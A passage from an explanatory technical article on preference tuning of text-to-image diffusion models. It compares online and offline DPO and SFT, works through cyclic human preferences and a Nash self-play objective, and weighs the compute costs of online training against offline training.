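Training on fresh samples helped DPO and hurt SFT. According to the paper, SFT did worse because images generated in only 10 steps are often poor, while the preferred images in Pick-a-Pic are generally better. SFT trains the model to reproduce the flaws in the generated images, but in DPO the flaws shared by both images in a pair should largely cancel. The paper attributes online DPO's advantage to pairs that match the model's current output.

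Offline DPO also uses human preferences from Pick-a-Pic, while online DPO labels its pairs with the same five scores used to evaluate the results. Online DPO is therefore trained directly to improve those scores, and the experiment cannot show how much of its 10-point lead comes from fresh images. The paper also states that offline SFT underperforms preference methods, but offline SFT beat offline DPO on four of the five scores.

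On SDXL, online SFT won an average of 43.1% of comparisons with the untuned model, and online DPO won 74.2%. The gap again suggests that short sampling harms SFT much more than DPO.

### Preferences that form a cycle

The assumption that one reward explains every choice can fail on fresh samples too. Suppose three equally large groups rank three images A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, from best to worst. Then two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of rewards fits these preferences, because A's reward would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three images the same reward and predicts a 50% preference rate for every pair.

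Tuning a model on equal rewards does not move it away from its reference. If the reference produces A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, the tuned model does the same. A model that always produced C would then win about 62% of comparisons against it.

The Nash approach works directly with the probability that people prefer one image to another. It treats training as a game between two models, each trained to produce images that people prefer to the other's, with a KL penalty for moving away from the reference model. At the equilibrium, neither model can improve its result by changing its output. Without the penalty, the equilibrium in this example is to produce each image a third of the time, and no other model's images would then be preferred in more than half of the comparisons.

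To approach the equilibrium, the paper has the model play against its own latest version $p_s$. The ideal next model is

$$p_{s+1}(x\mid c) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)^{\gamma}\; p_s(x\mid c)^{1-\gamma}\; \exp\!\big(P(x \succ p_s\mid c)/\eta\big),$$

where $P(x \succ p_s \mid c)$ is the chance that people prefer $x$ to an image from the latest model, and $\eta$ limits the size of each update. The practical loss is Diffusion-DPO with one change: a weighted average of the errors of the original reference and the latest model replaces the reference model's denoising errors. The likelihood surrogate remains.

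At $\gamma = 1$, the method is online DPO, and its ImageReward on Stable Diffusion 1.5 was 0.69. At $\gamma = 1/2$, ImageReward rose to 0.89 and the average win rate from 74.9% to 78.5%.

These gains provide little evidence about cycles, because the average rank puts the eight images for a prompt in a single order, so the pairs from one group cannot contain a cycle. The improvement may come mostly from letting the reference model follow the tuned model, which also helped in Kang and colleagues' experiments with a single common reward. A better test would use human choices that form cycles.

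### Why train offline at all?

Online methods clearly lead on GenEval. With pairs chosen by GenEval, FlowDPO and FlowCPO brought Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score to 0.81 and 0.84, compared with 0.95 to 0.98 for the online methods. Liu and colleagues report that Flow-GRPO beat SFT and FlowDPO, including their online versions, by a large margin.

Han and colleagues say they work offline because online sampling takes so much compute. How much offline training saves depends on where the pairs come from. Each step in the RAM comparison uses 48 prompts with 24 images each, so 270 steps require about 311,000 images. Han and colleagues' offline GenEval set needed 800,000, from 16 images for each of 50,000 prompts. But offline training can reuse such a set for many runs, and it doesn't have to keep a sampler and a judge running. With an existing dataset, it needs no new images. Once its images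 were ready, PNAPO needed only 20.8 GPU-hours on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, though it was aimed at general preference and gained much less on GenEval.

The stronger argument for offline training is that DPO can learn people's tastes directly from their choices. GenEval and text rendering suit online training well because a program can count cups or read a sign, but no such program exists for taste. Flow-GRPO's 5,000 steps would require about 5.8 million human judgements, more than five times the number of images in Pick-a-Pic v2. An online method therefore has to use a reward model for taste, and it inherits that model's biases.

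Developers have used offline preference losses on large released models. Besides Stable Diffusion 3, Liu and colleagues cite SkyReels-V2, a flow-based video generator, as an example. The case for offline training is stronger for video, because each fresh sample takes much longer to generate and longer for a person to judge.
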